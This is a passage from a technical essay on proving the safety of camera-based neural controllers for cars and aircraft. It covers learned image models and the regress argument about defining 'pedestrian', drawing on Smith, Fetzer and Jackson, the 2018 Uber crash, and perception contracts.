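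Of the studies in this section, only this one quantifies the mismatch and includes it in the guarantee. But the "real system" in these tests is Gym, so the margin measures how well one model imitates another. In another version of the paper, Geng and colleagues give certificates that hold only for the model and leave extending them to the real system for future work.

### Latent variables with a physical meaning

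In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (September 2026) kept the latent variables but gave them a physical meaning. Their model of the braking problem has only one, the sun's altitude, which ranges from 0 to 90 degrees. The network's main layers determine the image's geometry from the state, and the sun's altitude can only rescale and shift whole layers of the image near the end of the network. This probably suits changes in brightness better than shadows, which change length as the sun climbs.

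The theorem has the same form as before, but "for every z" now means "for every altitude of the sun from the horizon to directly overhead". An engineer can compare that range with an operational design domain that specifies "daylight", but could not do the same with four unnamed numbers between −0.01 and 0.01. The proof also covers cases where the sun jumps to a new altitude twenty times a second, which is more than any real drive requires.

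Akinwande and colleagues collected 13,056 frames from 240 drives in one town in CARLA and trained the model on 150 of them. On frames from drives outside its training set, it scored 0.823 for structural similarity, where 1 is a perfect match. The GAN that Cai and colleagues had used for colour images scored 0.489 with 135 times as many parameters. This comparison favours the new model, which receives the sun's altitude for each frame, while the GAN does not. A similar model for the taxiing aircraft had a smaller advantage, 0.904 against 0.849. That result is more convincing because the comparison favours the older generator, which is a copy of a network trained on the test pictures.

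The paper's other contribution is a better way of computing proofs. It first looks for crashes by sampling, then applies the proof methods that need less computation, and uses the more demanding ones only on cells that are still undecided. One very effective method works backwards from a collision to find the states that could lead to it. If the states the car can reach by some intermediate step do not overlap with those, the car is safe. This method settled 3,774 cells on the older grey-image generator.

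The results for the 10,000 cells of the braking problem at 20 control steps a second are:

| Method | Image model | Variation covered by the proof | Proved safe | Found unsafe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues, one step | Grey-image GAN | Four latent variables, ±0.01 | 0 | 3,463 | 6,537 |
| Cai and colleagues, three steps | Grey-image GAN | Four latent variables, ±0.01 | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
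| Akinwande and colleagues | Grey-image GAN | Four latent variables, ±0.01 | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Akinwande and colleagues | Colour world model | Sun altitude, 0–90° | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

The new procedure decides every cell that Cai and colleagues had left open, but only for the old generator, with its tiny range of latent variables. The advance is purely in computing proofs, and it took 1,043 hours on a high-end graphics processor. The improved image model appears only in the last row, where nearly all of the undecided cells are ones that Akinwande and colleagues had not yet analysed.

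Most of the unsafe cells are unsafe because the car cannot brake hard enough, not because of the camera or the controller. The car's maximum braking in this model is 7.93 m/s², so it needs about 57 metres to stop from 30 m/s. In nearly a third of the state space, no controller could stop the car in time.

The last row also depends on a change to the system under test. The original network for colour images uses attention, a mechanism that verifiers handle poorly, so Akinwande and colleagues replaced it with a simpler convolutional network. In 10 hours of computing, they proved 120 cells safe with the simpler network and only 10 with an attention network of the original size. But the simpler network's distance estimates were off by 38 cm on average, compared with 17 cm for the larger one, so a maker who needed a proof would have a reason to choose the less accurate network.

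Researchers have made less progress in showing that the image model matches the real world. Better scores on unseen CARLA frames are evidence that the model imitates CARLA well. Akinwande and colleagues write that no formal guarantee connects their model to the camera it replaces, and they suggest training on real camera data as a next step. The comparison images came from X-Plane in the taxiing studies and from CARLA in their braking study, so none of these generators has been compared with photographs of a real runway or street.

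### From a stopped car to a pedestrian

The obstacle in the braking studies is always stationary, and the images are too coarse to show a pedestrian properly. If a camera with a 90-degree field of view produces an image 32 pixels wide, each pixel covers about 2.5 metres at 40 metres. A person standing there would fill only part of one pixel.

A pedestrian who can move also adds variables to the state. More variables mean more cells, which slow the proof down, as they would for Yang and Rinard's road. Geng and colleagues later tried a braking problem with four variables, using a deterministic model and a time limit of 800 seconds. Their best method left 56% of the starting states undecided.

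Faster computers and better verifiers may solve those problems, but someone still has to list the ways in which pedestrians differ before physical latent variables can be used to represent them. Height, coat colour and walking pace are easy to include as ranges. A wheelchair is harder, because a person either uses one or does not. If the model has an input that runs from 0 for "on foot" to 1 for "in a wheelchair", a proof over the whole range covers images of something halfway between, which the detector may not need to recognise. The team would need to prove the two cases separately, and do the same for crutches, prams and mobility scooters.

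Outsiders can inspect and correct such a list or a hand-built simulator's scene description. A GAN trained on street recordings doesn't need a list, and it might learn to draw a mascot costume that no engineer would have thought of. But nobody can tell from the range of its latent variables whether the proof covers the costume or whether someone excluded it as an "artifact" by cutting the range off at 0.8.

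## The view that the definition problem has only moved

Each result proved in the last section is a statement about a model's images, such as "the aircraft returns to the centre line for every image this generator can produce". Critics say this leaves the original difficulty in place, because nobody can say formally whether a model's images cover every way a real pedestrian can look, just as nobody could say formally which images contain a pedestrian.

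### The regress argument

For the braking system, the objection runs as follows:

1. The proof covers the images that the input model can generate, and it counts as a pedestrian whatever the model's scene descriptions list as one.
2. The safety claim is about real pedestrians on the streets where the car will drive.
3. To get from the proof to the safety claim, the maker has to show that the model covers all real pedestrians and labels them correctly.
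4. Coverage and correct labelling both refer to real pedestrians, so stating them takes the concept that nobody could define.
5. If the maker brings in a second model to check the first, someone has to show that the second model covers and labels real pedestrians correctly, and the same goes for a third.

So at some point the maker has to accept a claim about real pedestrians without proof.

People who work with input models mostly accept the early steps of this argument. Girard-Satabin and colleagues write that the parameters for a simulated pedestrian specify what a pedestrian is according to the simulator's inner workings. Cai and colleagues likewise limit their claim to images from one generator.

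Step 4 is weaker than it looks. Nobody could write a rule over pixels, but coverage and correct labelling depend on H(w), which is about street scenes, and people judge street scenes all day without a definition. An engineer can state both conditions in plain English and go out to look for violations. She can't prove that the conditions hold, because a proof would need H as a formula. The argument therefore shows that nobody can prove the link between the model and the street, but it doesn't rule out good reasons to believe in it.

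Suppose a maker's simulator contains no wheelchair users, and the maker checks it against an image generator trained on street recordings. If the recordings contain none either, the two models agree and the gap stays hidden. (Sociologists of science describe a similar loop, the experimenters' regress, in which people judge an instrument by its results and the results by the instrument.) If the recordings do contain some, the comparison exposes the gap and the engineers add wheelchair users. The second model has then helped, but the maker still has to ask who is missing from both models, such as people on handcycles.

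The costumed person raises the same problem for labels. Suppose the generator draws a pedestrian in a cardboard robot suit, and a second network that checks the labels classifies the pedestrian as a stack of boxes. A third network would only add another label, without settling which one is correct. Somebody has to look at the picture or, if the scene is real, can also walk up to the boxes and see whether a person is inside, so the chain of checks ends with an observation rather than a proof.

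### Smith and the rising moon

The argument is older than today's neural networks. On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning radar station at Thule in Greenland reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The radar was picking up reflections from the rising moon, which its designers had not allowed for. Those assessing the threat doubted the report, partly because the Soviet leader was in New York, and no counter-attack followed. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) saw no reason to think that proving the warning software correct would have prevented the false alarm.

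Smith's explanation uses a diagram with the computer on the left, the world on the right and a model between them. Before writing a program, people decide which features of the world matter, and the result is the model. The program and its formal specification both use the model's terms. A proof shows that the two agree with each other, which Smith wanted computer scientists to call "relative consistency" instead of correctness. The proof doesn't cover the relation between the model and the world, so it couldn't have shown that the warning system's model of the sky left out the moon. Smith said that nobody had a theory of that relation.

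He gives an example of how a specification can be wrong even when the proof is sound. A programmer specifies a program that takes a number C and returns two numbers A and B with A × B = C, then proves the program correct. Given 14, it returns 1 and 14. The programmer rules out 1 as an answer and proves the program correct again, but now it could return −1 and −14.

Smith also discussed simulation, because nobody could test missile-defence software in a real nuclear war. He argued that simulations are also built from models, so they test only the left side of the diagram. On this view, a thousand test drives in CARLA have the same limitation as a proof over every scene CARLA can draw.

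This is true of a simulator that nobody has compared with anything else. Once engineers compare its images with street recordings, they are testing the right side of the diagram as well. Smith allowed for that kind of learning. When a robot arm reaches for a wheel on a conveyor belt, the result shows whether its model of the wheel was accurate, and people test their own models in the same way. But he added that robots and people need to be able to recover from their mistakes. A robot arm that misses one wheel can reach for the next, but a car that fails to brake for a pedestrian cannot try again.

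### The quarrel over program verification

Three years later, the philosopher James Fetzer (1988) made a more sweeping attack in *Program Verification*. He distinguished algorithms, which are logical structures, from programs, which cause things to happen in physical machines. He argued that people can prove facts about an algorithm by deduction alone but can learn how a machine will behave only from experience, so a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance "is not even a theoretical possibility".

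In *Editorial Process Verification* (1989), an angry letter to the journal, Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and seven other computer scientists called the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". They denied that their field had ever promised absolute guarantees, and they pointed out that the same reasoning would count against most of theoretical computer science. Fetzer replied on the next page that he had never called verification useless, only denied that it could guarantee performance.

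Other critics objected to the word "impossible". In *Fetzer*, a post to a system safety mailing list, Ladkin (2019) gives a short counterexample. If the specification is a statement that is true of everything, a single step of logic proves that any real program, running on real hardware, meets it. This counters the claim that nobody can verify a program at all, but a specification that every program meets won't protect anyone. As Smith argued, a proof's value depends on where its specification came from.

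The quarrel eased when Fetzer (1990) divided his position into separate claims in *Some Issues Lying Beneath a Recent Exchange of Views*. He denied that a formal proof can conclusively guarantee how a program will perform, but accepted that it gives relative, inconclusive evidence and should be one method among several for judging software. Charlie Martin, who had been arguing with him online, replied that he could disagree with effectively none of it.

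One of the better replies to Fetzer does not carry over to simulators. Barwise (1989) reports it in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, a survey of the dispute for mathematicians. According to this reply, electronic logic gates behave so nearly like the ideal gates of a proof that the difference is inconsequential, and anyone who denies this might as well deny that mathematics can describe physical things. This is a good defence of proofs about computers because engineers build chips to match a logical design, but a simulator may have to model pedestrians, who are not built to match a design. Barwise recognised this difficulty, writing that modelling the computer or even the solar system is "a piece of cake" next to modelling a system's users and surroundings. He added that many of the faults people call bugs are cases in which nobody foresaw some situation the program would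 meet.

### What "pedestrian" means and what pedestrians look like

Software engineers have a working method for words that lack a formal definition. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, divides the description of a system into three parts. The requirement R says what people want to be true of the world, for example that the car hits no pedestrians. The specification S says what the machine must do. The environment assertions E say how the world behaves whatever the machine does. The engineers then have to show

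E, S ⊢ R,

which means that R follows from E and S without any further knowledge of the world.

For the braking system, S would require the car to brake whenever the camera's image is close enough to a generated image with a pedestrian in its description. E would contain the assumptions of coverage and correct labelling, along with facts about tyres and wet roads. On this view, the premise that the critics object to is an environment assertion, which software projects routinely rely on. A lift controller, for example, can bring the lift to the right floor only if the motor, the shaft and the floor sensors behave as its designers assume.

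The words in R and E still have to refer to something. Jackson makes the connection with *designations*, each of which pairs a formal term with an informal rule for recognising the thing it stands for. He developed the idea with Pamela Zave, and Zave sums up their joint paper, *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997), by saying that when it comes to requirements, the environment is the only thing. One of Jackson's examples is

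Mother(x, y) ≅ x is the genetic mother of y.

The word "genetic" is there because "mother" alone would leave a reader unsure about stepmothers and adoptive mothers. A designation for the braking system might be

Pedestrian(x) ≅ x is a living person on or beside the road, on foot or using a wheelchair or other walking aid.

This is informal, but it settles many cases. It clearly includes the wheelchair user and the person in the costume, and it excludes a life-size poster.

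People can define "pedestrian" well enough for most purposes, so the regress argument's claim that nobody can define the word is a little misleading. But a proof about images needs a list of everything pedestrians can look like to a camera, which nobody can provide. Perfecting the definition would not help a maker know whether the simulator draws enough kinds of clothing.

Jackson accepts that recognition rules are imperfect, but they have to be good enough for the world as it is and will be while the system is in use. "b is a bird" is good enough for software in a children's zoo but not for a study of evolution. He also points out that a claim that a system meets a requirement can't be more accurate than the link between the formal terms and the world. If competent people disagreed about one street scene in 10,000, even a flawless proof could not support a claim that the system misses only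 one pedestrian in a million.

Mistakes in this link can be serious. Jackson gives the example of a control panel that contributed to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. The panel showed that a valve was shut when it was open, because the indicator responded to the current in the electromagnet that worked the valve, not to the valve's position. CARLA's missing wheelchair files cause the same kind of error, since the scene description records only what the engineer asked for.

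In his 1945 essay "Verifiability", the philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued that no rule for using a word, however carefully written, can foresee every case. He imagined a creature that looks and behaves like a cat and then grows to a gigantic size. The ordinary rules for using the word "cat" don't settle whether it is still one, because nobody had such a case in mind. Waismann called this feature of words *open texture*. He distinguished it from vagueness, which people can reduce by making a rule more precise.

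"Pedestrian" has open texture too. When rental electric scooters spread through many cities around 2018, officials had to decide whether to class riders with pedestrians, with cyclists or separately. Some travellers now ride through airports on motorised suitcases, and it is unclear how to classify them under the designation above.

Open texture matters less for safety than for law, since a car should brake for someone on a motorised suitcase however the law classifies them. But it counts against any claim that a maker has established coverage permanently. A new kind of road user brings new images, so a model that covered the streets in 2017 could have failed to cover them a year later.

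### A woman pushing a bicycle

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its report on the crash in 2019.

According to the Board, the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then as "other", and switched between the two several times before classifying her as a bicycle. Later it changed the classification again. It never classified her as a pedestrian. The Board noted that the design did not account for people who cross a road away from a crosswalk.

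The changes of category also made the software's predictions worse. Whenever it reclassified an object, it stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but the software repeatedly treated her as stationary or as travelling along a lane. It detected that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact, and then waited one second before braking, a delay Uber had built in to deal with false alarms.

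The human operator had been looking at her phone, and the Board gave her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors.

The crash did not involve a formal proof, so it isn't a case of a verified system failing, but a proof could have missed the problem. Suppose Uber's engineers had built a simulator on the same assumptions as the car's software, with walkers only at crosswalks and a rider on every bicycle. They could have proved a detector correct on every scene in that simulator, and the result would not have applied to Herzberg. A more careful definition of "pedestrian" would not have helped, since almost anyone would call a woman pushing a bicycle a pedestrian, and the simulator would still have lacked scenes like hers. Smith had mentioned a milder case in 1985, when he noted that cyclists often have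 trouble with automatic traffic lights because a bicycle contains too little iron to trigger the detectors under the road.

The crash also suggests a way to rely less on the word "pedestrian". The sensors had detected something solid moving into the car's lane, and a rule to brake for any large solid object on a collision course would have applied to Herzberg whatever label the software gave her. Jackson advises engineers to build their descriptions from terms that people can recognise reliably, and "solid object" fits that advice better than "pedestrian". The rule doesn't remove the problem, because the car still has to predict where an object is going, and a person at the kerb is more likely to enter the road than a parked motorcycle is. A car that relied on the rule alone would also brake for things that were never going to be in its way.

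### Does the argument prove too much?

Most of the five-step argument also applies to the hospital lift, whose brake can hold 600 kg, if "load" replaces "pedestrian". The calculation covers the loads in the engineer's model, but the safety claim is about real beds and patients, and no calculation can connect the two. Yet people don't generally object that brake calculations only move the problem of lift safety.

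Barwise made this reply in general terms. People can learn about the world from a theorem about a model to the extent that the model fits, and usually nobody can prove mathematically that it does. He regards this as a limit on all applied mathematics. The mistake, he says, is to confuse the model with what it represents, which he calls the "Fallacy of Identification". If this limit made proofs about simulators worthless, it would also make the calculations behind bridges worthless, so the objection can't be right in that form.

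Critics can answer that loads are easier to check than pedestrians. A scale measures kilograms regardless of what anyone considers heavy, while no instrument identifies pedestrians that directly. A thermal camera detects warmth, but dogs are also warm, and a thick costume may hide the wearer's heat, so somebody has to decide which readings come from people.

This is true, but human judgement is a rather good instrument here. At two metres, almost everybody can tell a person in a mascot costume from a statue, and anyone unsure can check by speaking to it. Medical researchers check many cancer tests against the opinion of pathologists, who probably disagree with one another more often than passers-by disagree about who is a person. However, people judge one scene at a time, while coverage is a claim about every scene. This can't be the whole difference between human judgement and a scale either,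 because a scale also weighs one bed at a time.

A more important difference is that loads can be ranked. A brake that can hold 600 kg can also hold 400 kg, so the engineer needs to find only the heaviest load. No single pedestrian can serve as the hardest case for a detector, which might find a small child in dark clothes and still miss a tall man in a wheelchair. Whoever checks the model has to consider each kind of pedestrian separately, and cannot derive the list of kinds from a law of nature. Smith made a similar point when he wrote that models do best in orderly areas, such as the flight paths of aircraft approaching an airport, and worst where people act on their own intentions.

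So perception differs from lift brakes in degree. Both need a premise that nobody can prove, but the premise about pedestrians is much harder to check and more likely to be false.

It also matters where the problem has moved. Nobody could begin to say which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian, but a hand-built simulator replaces that question with two that outsiders can help to answer: whether the list of road users leaves anyone out, and whether the pictures match their descriptions. A reader who finds someone missing shows that the list is incomplete, but it may still be incomplete even if many readers find no one missing.

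A generative model with unnamed latent variables has no such list to read, so the definition problem has moved somewhere harder to see.

### Nothing gained, or something left unproved

Critics can draw a strong or a weak conclusion from the regress argument. The strong one is that the maker learns nothing about real streets from the proof. The weak one is that the case for the car's safety still contains a premise that nobody has proved.

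The strong claim is false as a general rule. An unverified detector can miss a pedestrian because the model does not cover the scene, or it can miss one in a scene that the model covers and labels correctly. A proof rules out the second kind of failure, even in scenes that no tester tried.

A proof also makes real failures more informative. If a car with a verified detector fails to report a pedestrian, and its software is running as the proof assumes, the model must have left that scene out or labelled it wrongly. The engineers then know to repair the model. With an unverified detector, they might spend months on the simulator when the fault was in the network.

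But the strong claim can be true, or nearly true, of a particular proof. If a model covers almost nothing that the camera will record, a proof that the detector never fails inside the model hardly matters. The proof could even make people less safe if a maker relied on it and did less testing. In 1989, Fetzer objected to people pursuing verification in the false belief that it guarantees performance. A year later, he wrote that formal assessment alone might be enough for a Nintendo game but not for radiation therapy, and that the need for testing grows with the harm a mistake could do. By that standard, a braking system clearly needs testing as well as formal assessment.

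The weak claim is true, and faster verifiers or more realistic simulators won't change that. A proof about streets has to start from some statement about streets, and somebody has to accept that statement on other grounds. Smith held roughly this view. He thought proofs were useful because trying to write one makes programmers spell out their model and often uncovers errors. He described a proof as extra insurance on top of experience with the system in real use, and he objected most to the word "correct". By his standard, a car maker could advertise a detector that provably finds every pedestrian its simulator can draw under the stated conditions, but not one that provably finds every pedestrian.

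## The reply from conservative models

A safety case for a car has to start from some unproved statement about real streets, but that statement doesn't have to be exact. Engineers designing a lift brake need only an upper limit on the load, and some researchers treat perception the same way. They use a *conservative model*, which deliberately allows more than can really happen. A proof that holds for such a model also holds for the real world, provided that the model allows everything that can really happen.

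### Why inclusion is enough

Let s be the true state of the system, such as the car's speed and its distance from a pedestrian. Let e stand for everything else that affects the picture, such as the light and the pedestrian's clothes. The camera and the network together report a value o(s, e), for example an estimated distance. If D(s, y) is the state one step after the controller acts on a reported value y, the real system moves according to

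sₜ₊₁ = D(sₜ, o(sₜ, e)).

A conservative model replaces the single reported value with a set M(s) of values that the network might report in state s. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, require two things of this set:

- **Conformance:** o(s, e) is in M(s), for every s and e that the safety claim covers.
- **Correctness:** the system stays safe even if the reported value can be any member of M(s) at every step.

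Suppose both conditions hold and the system starts in a state the proof covers. By conformance, the value the network actually outputs is in M(s₀), so the real next state is one the model allows. The same reasoning applies at s₁ and every later step. Every real run is therefore a run of the model, and by correctness all of the model's runs are safe.

The argument is valid however many impossible values M(s) contains, as long as it includes every real one. This differs from the standard people usually apply to simulators, because a crude set of ranges can meet it while a very realistic simulator that leaves out one real case does not.

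Li and colleagues point out that the argument can look circular. Conformance has to hold in every state that the real system can reach, so engineers seem to need to know those states before they can prove what they are. Li and colleagues address this by starting with a very rough overestimate of the reachable states. Engineers can also limit the conformance check to states that the model can reach, because the step-by-step argument never leaves them.

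The two conditions are in tension. If M(s) contains every possible value, conformance is certain, but the camera gives the controller no information and correctness usually fails.

### A car that keeps to its lane

The taxiing proof by Katz and colleagues used little more than the smallest and largest steering angle in each cell of the state space. Also in 2021, Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues built their method in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* around a set of allowed perception values. Later papers from their group at the University of Illinois call such a set a *perception contract*.

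Hsieh and colleagues test a small electric car in a simulator. A network called LaneNet finds the lane markings in each image, and further calculations turn these into the car's offset from the lane centre and its heading error. They consider offsets of up to 1.2 metres and headings of up to 15 degrees either way, and divide these states into cells.

In each cell, Hsieh and colleagues run the perception system on at least 300 images and fit a linear formula that predicts the reported value from the true one. The formula gives the centre of M(s) and allows for steady biases, such as a network that always places the car too far left. The radius comes from the safety requirement instead of the images. An optimiser looks for the reported value closest to the centre that would make the controller break the requirement, and they set the radius just below that distance. Correctness therefore holds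 by construction, and they also check it on the controller's code with a program verifier.

Hsieh and colleagues then measure how often the values reported for a separate set of test images fall inside M(s). With the finest division, into 160 cells, the share is above 90% in several cells but very low in a band that includes the centre of the lane. They require that the car's tracking error never grow from one step to the next. If the car is already centred and pointing straight ahead, almost any misreading will make the error grow, so the permitted radius shrinks towards zero. They consider this less of a problem because the car is where it should be. That is reasonable, but the proof still doesn't apply in those states, and a car that keeps its lane well will spend most of its time in them.

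Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that the problem of verifying the network is "shifted to the problem of proving that M is an abstraction", and they offer statistical evidence for conformance instead of a formal proof. They also warn against reading a score of 90% as a 90% chance that the car is safe. Their test images are spread evenly over each cell, three types of straight road and two kinds of light, but real driving would produce a different mix.

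### An aircraft that lands by camera

Li and colleagues let the data determine the radius and check safety afterwards. They study an aircraft that begins its approach 2.3 km from the touchdown point and 120 metres above the ground. A network finds known points on the runway in each image, and a geometric calculation turns them into the aircraft's position and angle. To be safe, the aircraft has to stay inside a series of boxes that shrink towards the runway. The surroundings vary in the brightness of the ambient light and the angle of the sun.

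Their algorithm fits a contract that should contain at least 90% of the reported values, with some slack for sampling error. If an aircraft in the model can leave the boxes, the algorithm splits the set of starting positions, removes lighting conditions in which perception is poor, and fits a new contract. After 12 rounds, it found a contract under which every modelled landing stays inside the boxes.

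The removed conditions include some sun angles at which glare hides the runway even though the ambient light is close to normal. In dimmer light, the same sun helps the network. Li and colleagues simulated 10 landings under removed conditions, and 8 left the boxes, so the algorithm was removing real hazards. But removing lighting conditions narrows the safety claim, whereas a conservative model is supposed to work by being wide.

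The final contract contained 92.4% of the reported values in the data used to build it. In 30 new simulated landings, it contained 98.6% of about 30,000 values. The inclusion argument covers a landing only if the contract contains all of its values, but about 410 values fell outside, an average of nearly 14 per landing. All 30 landings stayed inside the boxes, although one left the region the model had predicted. For many of these flights, then, the evidence of safety may be the test result, not the theorem. The aircraft probably stayed safe because one bad reading cannot move it far, but the contract doesn't include that fact.

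In a second study, of a drone flying through a series of gates, Li and colleagues aimed for only 70% conformance because the perception system was so sensitive to its surroundings, and they measured 72.4%. All 20 simulated flights under the approved conditions were safe, compared with 1 of 20 under other conditions.

Both studies measured conformance on simulated images, so the critics' question about how well a simulator covers the real world also applies to the contract. Li and colleagues also accept that their results make sense only if the conditions in use follow the same distribution as the samples used to build the contract.

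### Working back from a reading

A car on the road knows what its network reports but not the true state, so it can't look up M(s). It can use the contract in reverse. For a reading y, the set

M⁻¹(y) = {s : y is in M(s)}

contains every state that could have produced y, if conformance holds. This is an *inverse perception contract*.

*Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2023) tested the idea on a real quadcopter. Its camera looked for a landing pad marked with a pattern like a QR code. The researchers measured the pad's true position beforehand and used a motion-capture system to record the quadcopter's. From 5,000 examples, they trained a network to output an ellipsoid that should contain the pad. The quadcopter landed only if the ellipsoid fit inside a 10 × 10 × 5 cm box. Otherwise, it moved and took another measurement. It landed safely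 in all 10 trials, while a version that relied on every camera reading failed in 9 of 10.

Because the test used a real camera, its results do not depend on how well a simulator draws landing pads, but they do depend on the camera's settings. The ellipsoid missed the pad in 0.19% of measurements under the settings used in training. When Sun and colleagues changed the size of a software buffer, which delayed the images, the share rose to as much as 11.05%, even though the room, pad and camera were the same. A contract can evidently stop being conservative after a change that most people would not consider a new environment.

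*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) applies a similar method to cruise control in CARLA. For each reading, a network outputs many guesses about the true state, and the car drives as if the most dangerous guess were true. For example, if the guesses for a reading of 30 metres go as low as 22 metres, the controller uses 22.

They tried 54 combinations of road, weather and controller. With perfect information, the car completed all of them safely. With the ordinary perception system, it failed in the 45 combinations with bad weather. The correction made 33 of those safe and added only 2.8% to the average journey time. In the other 12, the logs showed that the true state had fallen outside the set of guesses.

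On separate test data, the true state was inside the set 91.2% of the time. The figure for the landing contract was similar, at 92.4%, but all 30 test landings were safe, while more than a quarter of the bad-weather drives were not. The two percentages measure slightly different things, but the contrast suggests that an average conformance score is a poor guide to safety. The average doesn't reflect when errors occur, and ten bad readings in a row just before a collision could be fatal even though the same number scattered over a journey may do no harm.

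### How wide can a contract be?

Suppose the braking car is travelling at 50 km/h, or about 13.9 m/s, and can brake at 8 m/s². Ignoring reaction time, the car's stopping distance is about 12 metres, so it must brake for any pedestrian in its path within that distance. Needless emergency braking is also dangerous, because the vehicle behind may run into the car. Suppose the maker forbids emergency braking when the nearest pedestrian is more than 30 metres away.

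If the contract allows distance errors of up to r metres, a reading of y means that the pedestrian is somewhere between y − r and y + r. The car must brake if y − r ≤ 12, and must not brake if y + r > 30. Both rules apply to the same reading when

30 − r < y ≤ 12 + r.

With r = 2, the car has a safe action for every reading. It brakes at readings up to 14 metres, does not brake above 28, and may do either in between. But when r is greater than 9, some readings have no safe action. With r = 10, a reading of 21 metres could come from a pedestrian 11 metres away, when the car must brake, or 31 metres away, when it must not. The proof then fails, even if the detector's real errors never exceed 2 metres.

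A cautious maker would like a large r, because that makes conformance more likely. The rules limit r to 9 metres at this speed. At 30 km/h, the car can stop in just over 4 metres and the limit rises to nearly 13.

If the maker drops the rule against needless braking, a proof is possible for any r, because the car can obey the remaining rule by standing still. Miao and colleagues exclude this solution as trivial and judge their correction partly by how little it slows the car.

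### Bounding every image of a known scene

A perception contract widens the network's output, so engineers can only check inclusion on samples. Another approach widens the set of images that go into the network. Researchers can prove inclusion for this set because they know the rules by which a scene becomes an image.

Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, divide the picture into separate objects instead of setting limits on pixel noise, which even a slight turn of the camera can exceed. Each object has a mask that marks its pixels and a rule for how it moves or rotates when the state changes.

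Estornell and colleagues give the example of Acrobot, a simulated pair of linked arms. When the first arm's angle is between 45 and 50 degrees and the second's is between 10 and 13, the method calculates a lower and an upper limit for each pixel of each arm over those ranges. It then layers the arms into one picture and passes the limits through the controller and the equations of motion. The resulting set contains every state the system can reach. They contrast this with methods based on learned image generators, which may fail to produce some images that the camera would record.

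This guarantee is stronger than the one from a perception contract, but it assumes that the list of objects is complete. The list is complete for Acrobot because the program draws the arms from a known design. For a street, someone would have to supply a mask and a rule of motion for every object, and a pedestrian without a mask would not appear in any of the pictures.

*Abstract Rendering*, the method for scenes made of soft coloured blobs, has the same strength and limit. Yangge Li, who led the landing study, also led this work, which proves that every pixel stays within the method's colour limits. The scene can vary as well as the camera position. In one test, Li and colleagues let the trees move by up to a metre, and in another they varied the trees' colour.

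The theorem is about what a renderer draws from a given set of blobs. One of the scenes reconstructs a real garden. If a person walks into that garden after the photographer has left, the calculated images will not contain that person, however widely the camera moves. The engineers could add blobs for a person, but they would then face the coverage question again, because they would have to decide which people to add.

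Widening also has a drawback here. Li and colleagues measure the gap between the upper and lower limits for each pixel, which can be at most about 1.73, the distance from black to white. For a small sideways movement of the camera in the garden, the average gap was 1.10, compared with 0.08 among views sampled at random from the same range. Sampling can miss the extremes, but most of this difference probably comes from the method rounding outwards at each stage of the calculation. In 10 of the 13 tests, at least one pixel had limits that ran from black to white. If many of the pixels where a pedestrian stands have such wide limits, the verifier must also allow for pictures without the pedestrian, so it can't prove that the detector will respond.

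Dividing the range of camera positions into smaller parts tightens the limits only gradually. In one scene with pine trees, going from 100 parts to 200 reduced the average gap from 0.47 to 0.41 but increased the computing time from 48 to 82 minutes. Li and colleagues also found that long, thin blobs made the limits much looser, so they retrained one scene to avoid them. This is sensible engineering, but it changes the model to make the proof easier, so someone should check that the new scene still matches the original.

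### Ranges on error probabilities

Peper and colleagues use ranges of probabilities instead of sets of values. They divide the possible states into cells and estimate how often the perception system reports each cell when the vehicle is in a given one. The exact probabilities are unknown, but recorded runs give a range for each. If a certain misreading occurs in 30 of 1,000 trials, its true rate probably lies between about 2% and 4%.

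An *interval Markov decision process* is a model that allows every combination of probabilities within such ranges. Software then finds the combination with the highest chance of failure. If that chance is acceptable, the chance of failure is also acceptable for any real system whose probabilities lie within the ranges.

Peper and colleagues distinguish a *sound* model, which definitely contains the real system, from a *statistically sound* one, which contains it with a stated level of confidence. Their data can establish only the second kind, and the confidence level becomes part of the final guarantee. They use fresh runs to calculate the probability that the system still lies inside the model in new surroundings. They criticise work on perception contracts for giving no guarantee when the visual conditions change. The quadcopter's buffer test had already shown how quickly a contract can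 fail after a change in the system.

This is a more honest way to state inclusion than combining a theorem that assumes 100% conformance with a measured conformance of 92%. Its conclusion is weaker, since it puts an upper limit on the chance of an accident without ruling one out.

### The pedestrian who produces no reading

Supporters of perception contracts have a good answer to the regress argument. A statement such as "the reported distance is within 2 metres of the true one" does not mention pixels, coats or wheelchairs, so nobody has to define what a pedestrian looks like. Errors can also be ranked by size, so a proof that allows for errors of up to 5 metres covers every smaller error.

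This answer works well for lanes, runways and landing pads. An aircraft only has to work out where the runway is, not whether there is one. The answer also works for a pedestrian the detector has already found. The same limit on distance errors applies to a wheelchair user and to someone in a mascot costume, and an engineer can test that limit with a laser rangefinder.

But a detector can also miss a pedestrian completely. The perception system that Miao and colleagues use estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead "provided there is one", and one of their pictures shows it failing to detect a vehicle in bad weather. A miss like this can't be measured as an error in metres, because there is no estimate to compare with the true distance.

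Suppose a pedestrian is standing 10 metres ahead. Under the contract, M(s) either includes the report "nothing ahead" for that state or excludes it. If M(s) includes it, the report no longer rules out a pedestrian, and the car has to brake on every empty street. If M(s) excludes it, conformance includes the claim that the detector never misses a pedestrian at 10 metres, so the maker is now assuming the requirement it wanted to prove. Testing that assumption also brings back human judgement, since somebody has to know that a pedestrian was there to count the miss.

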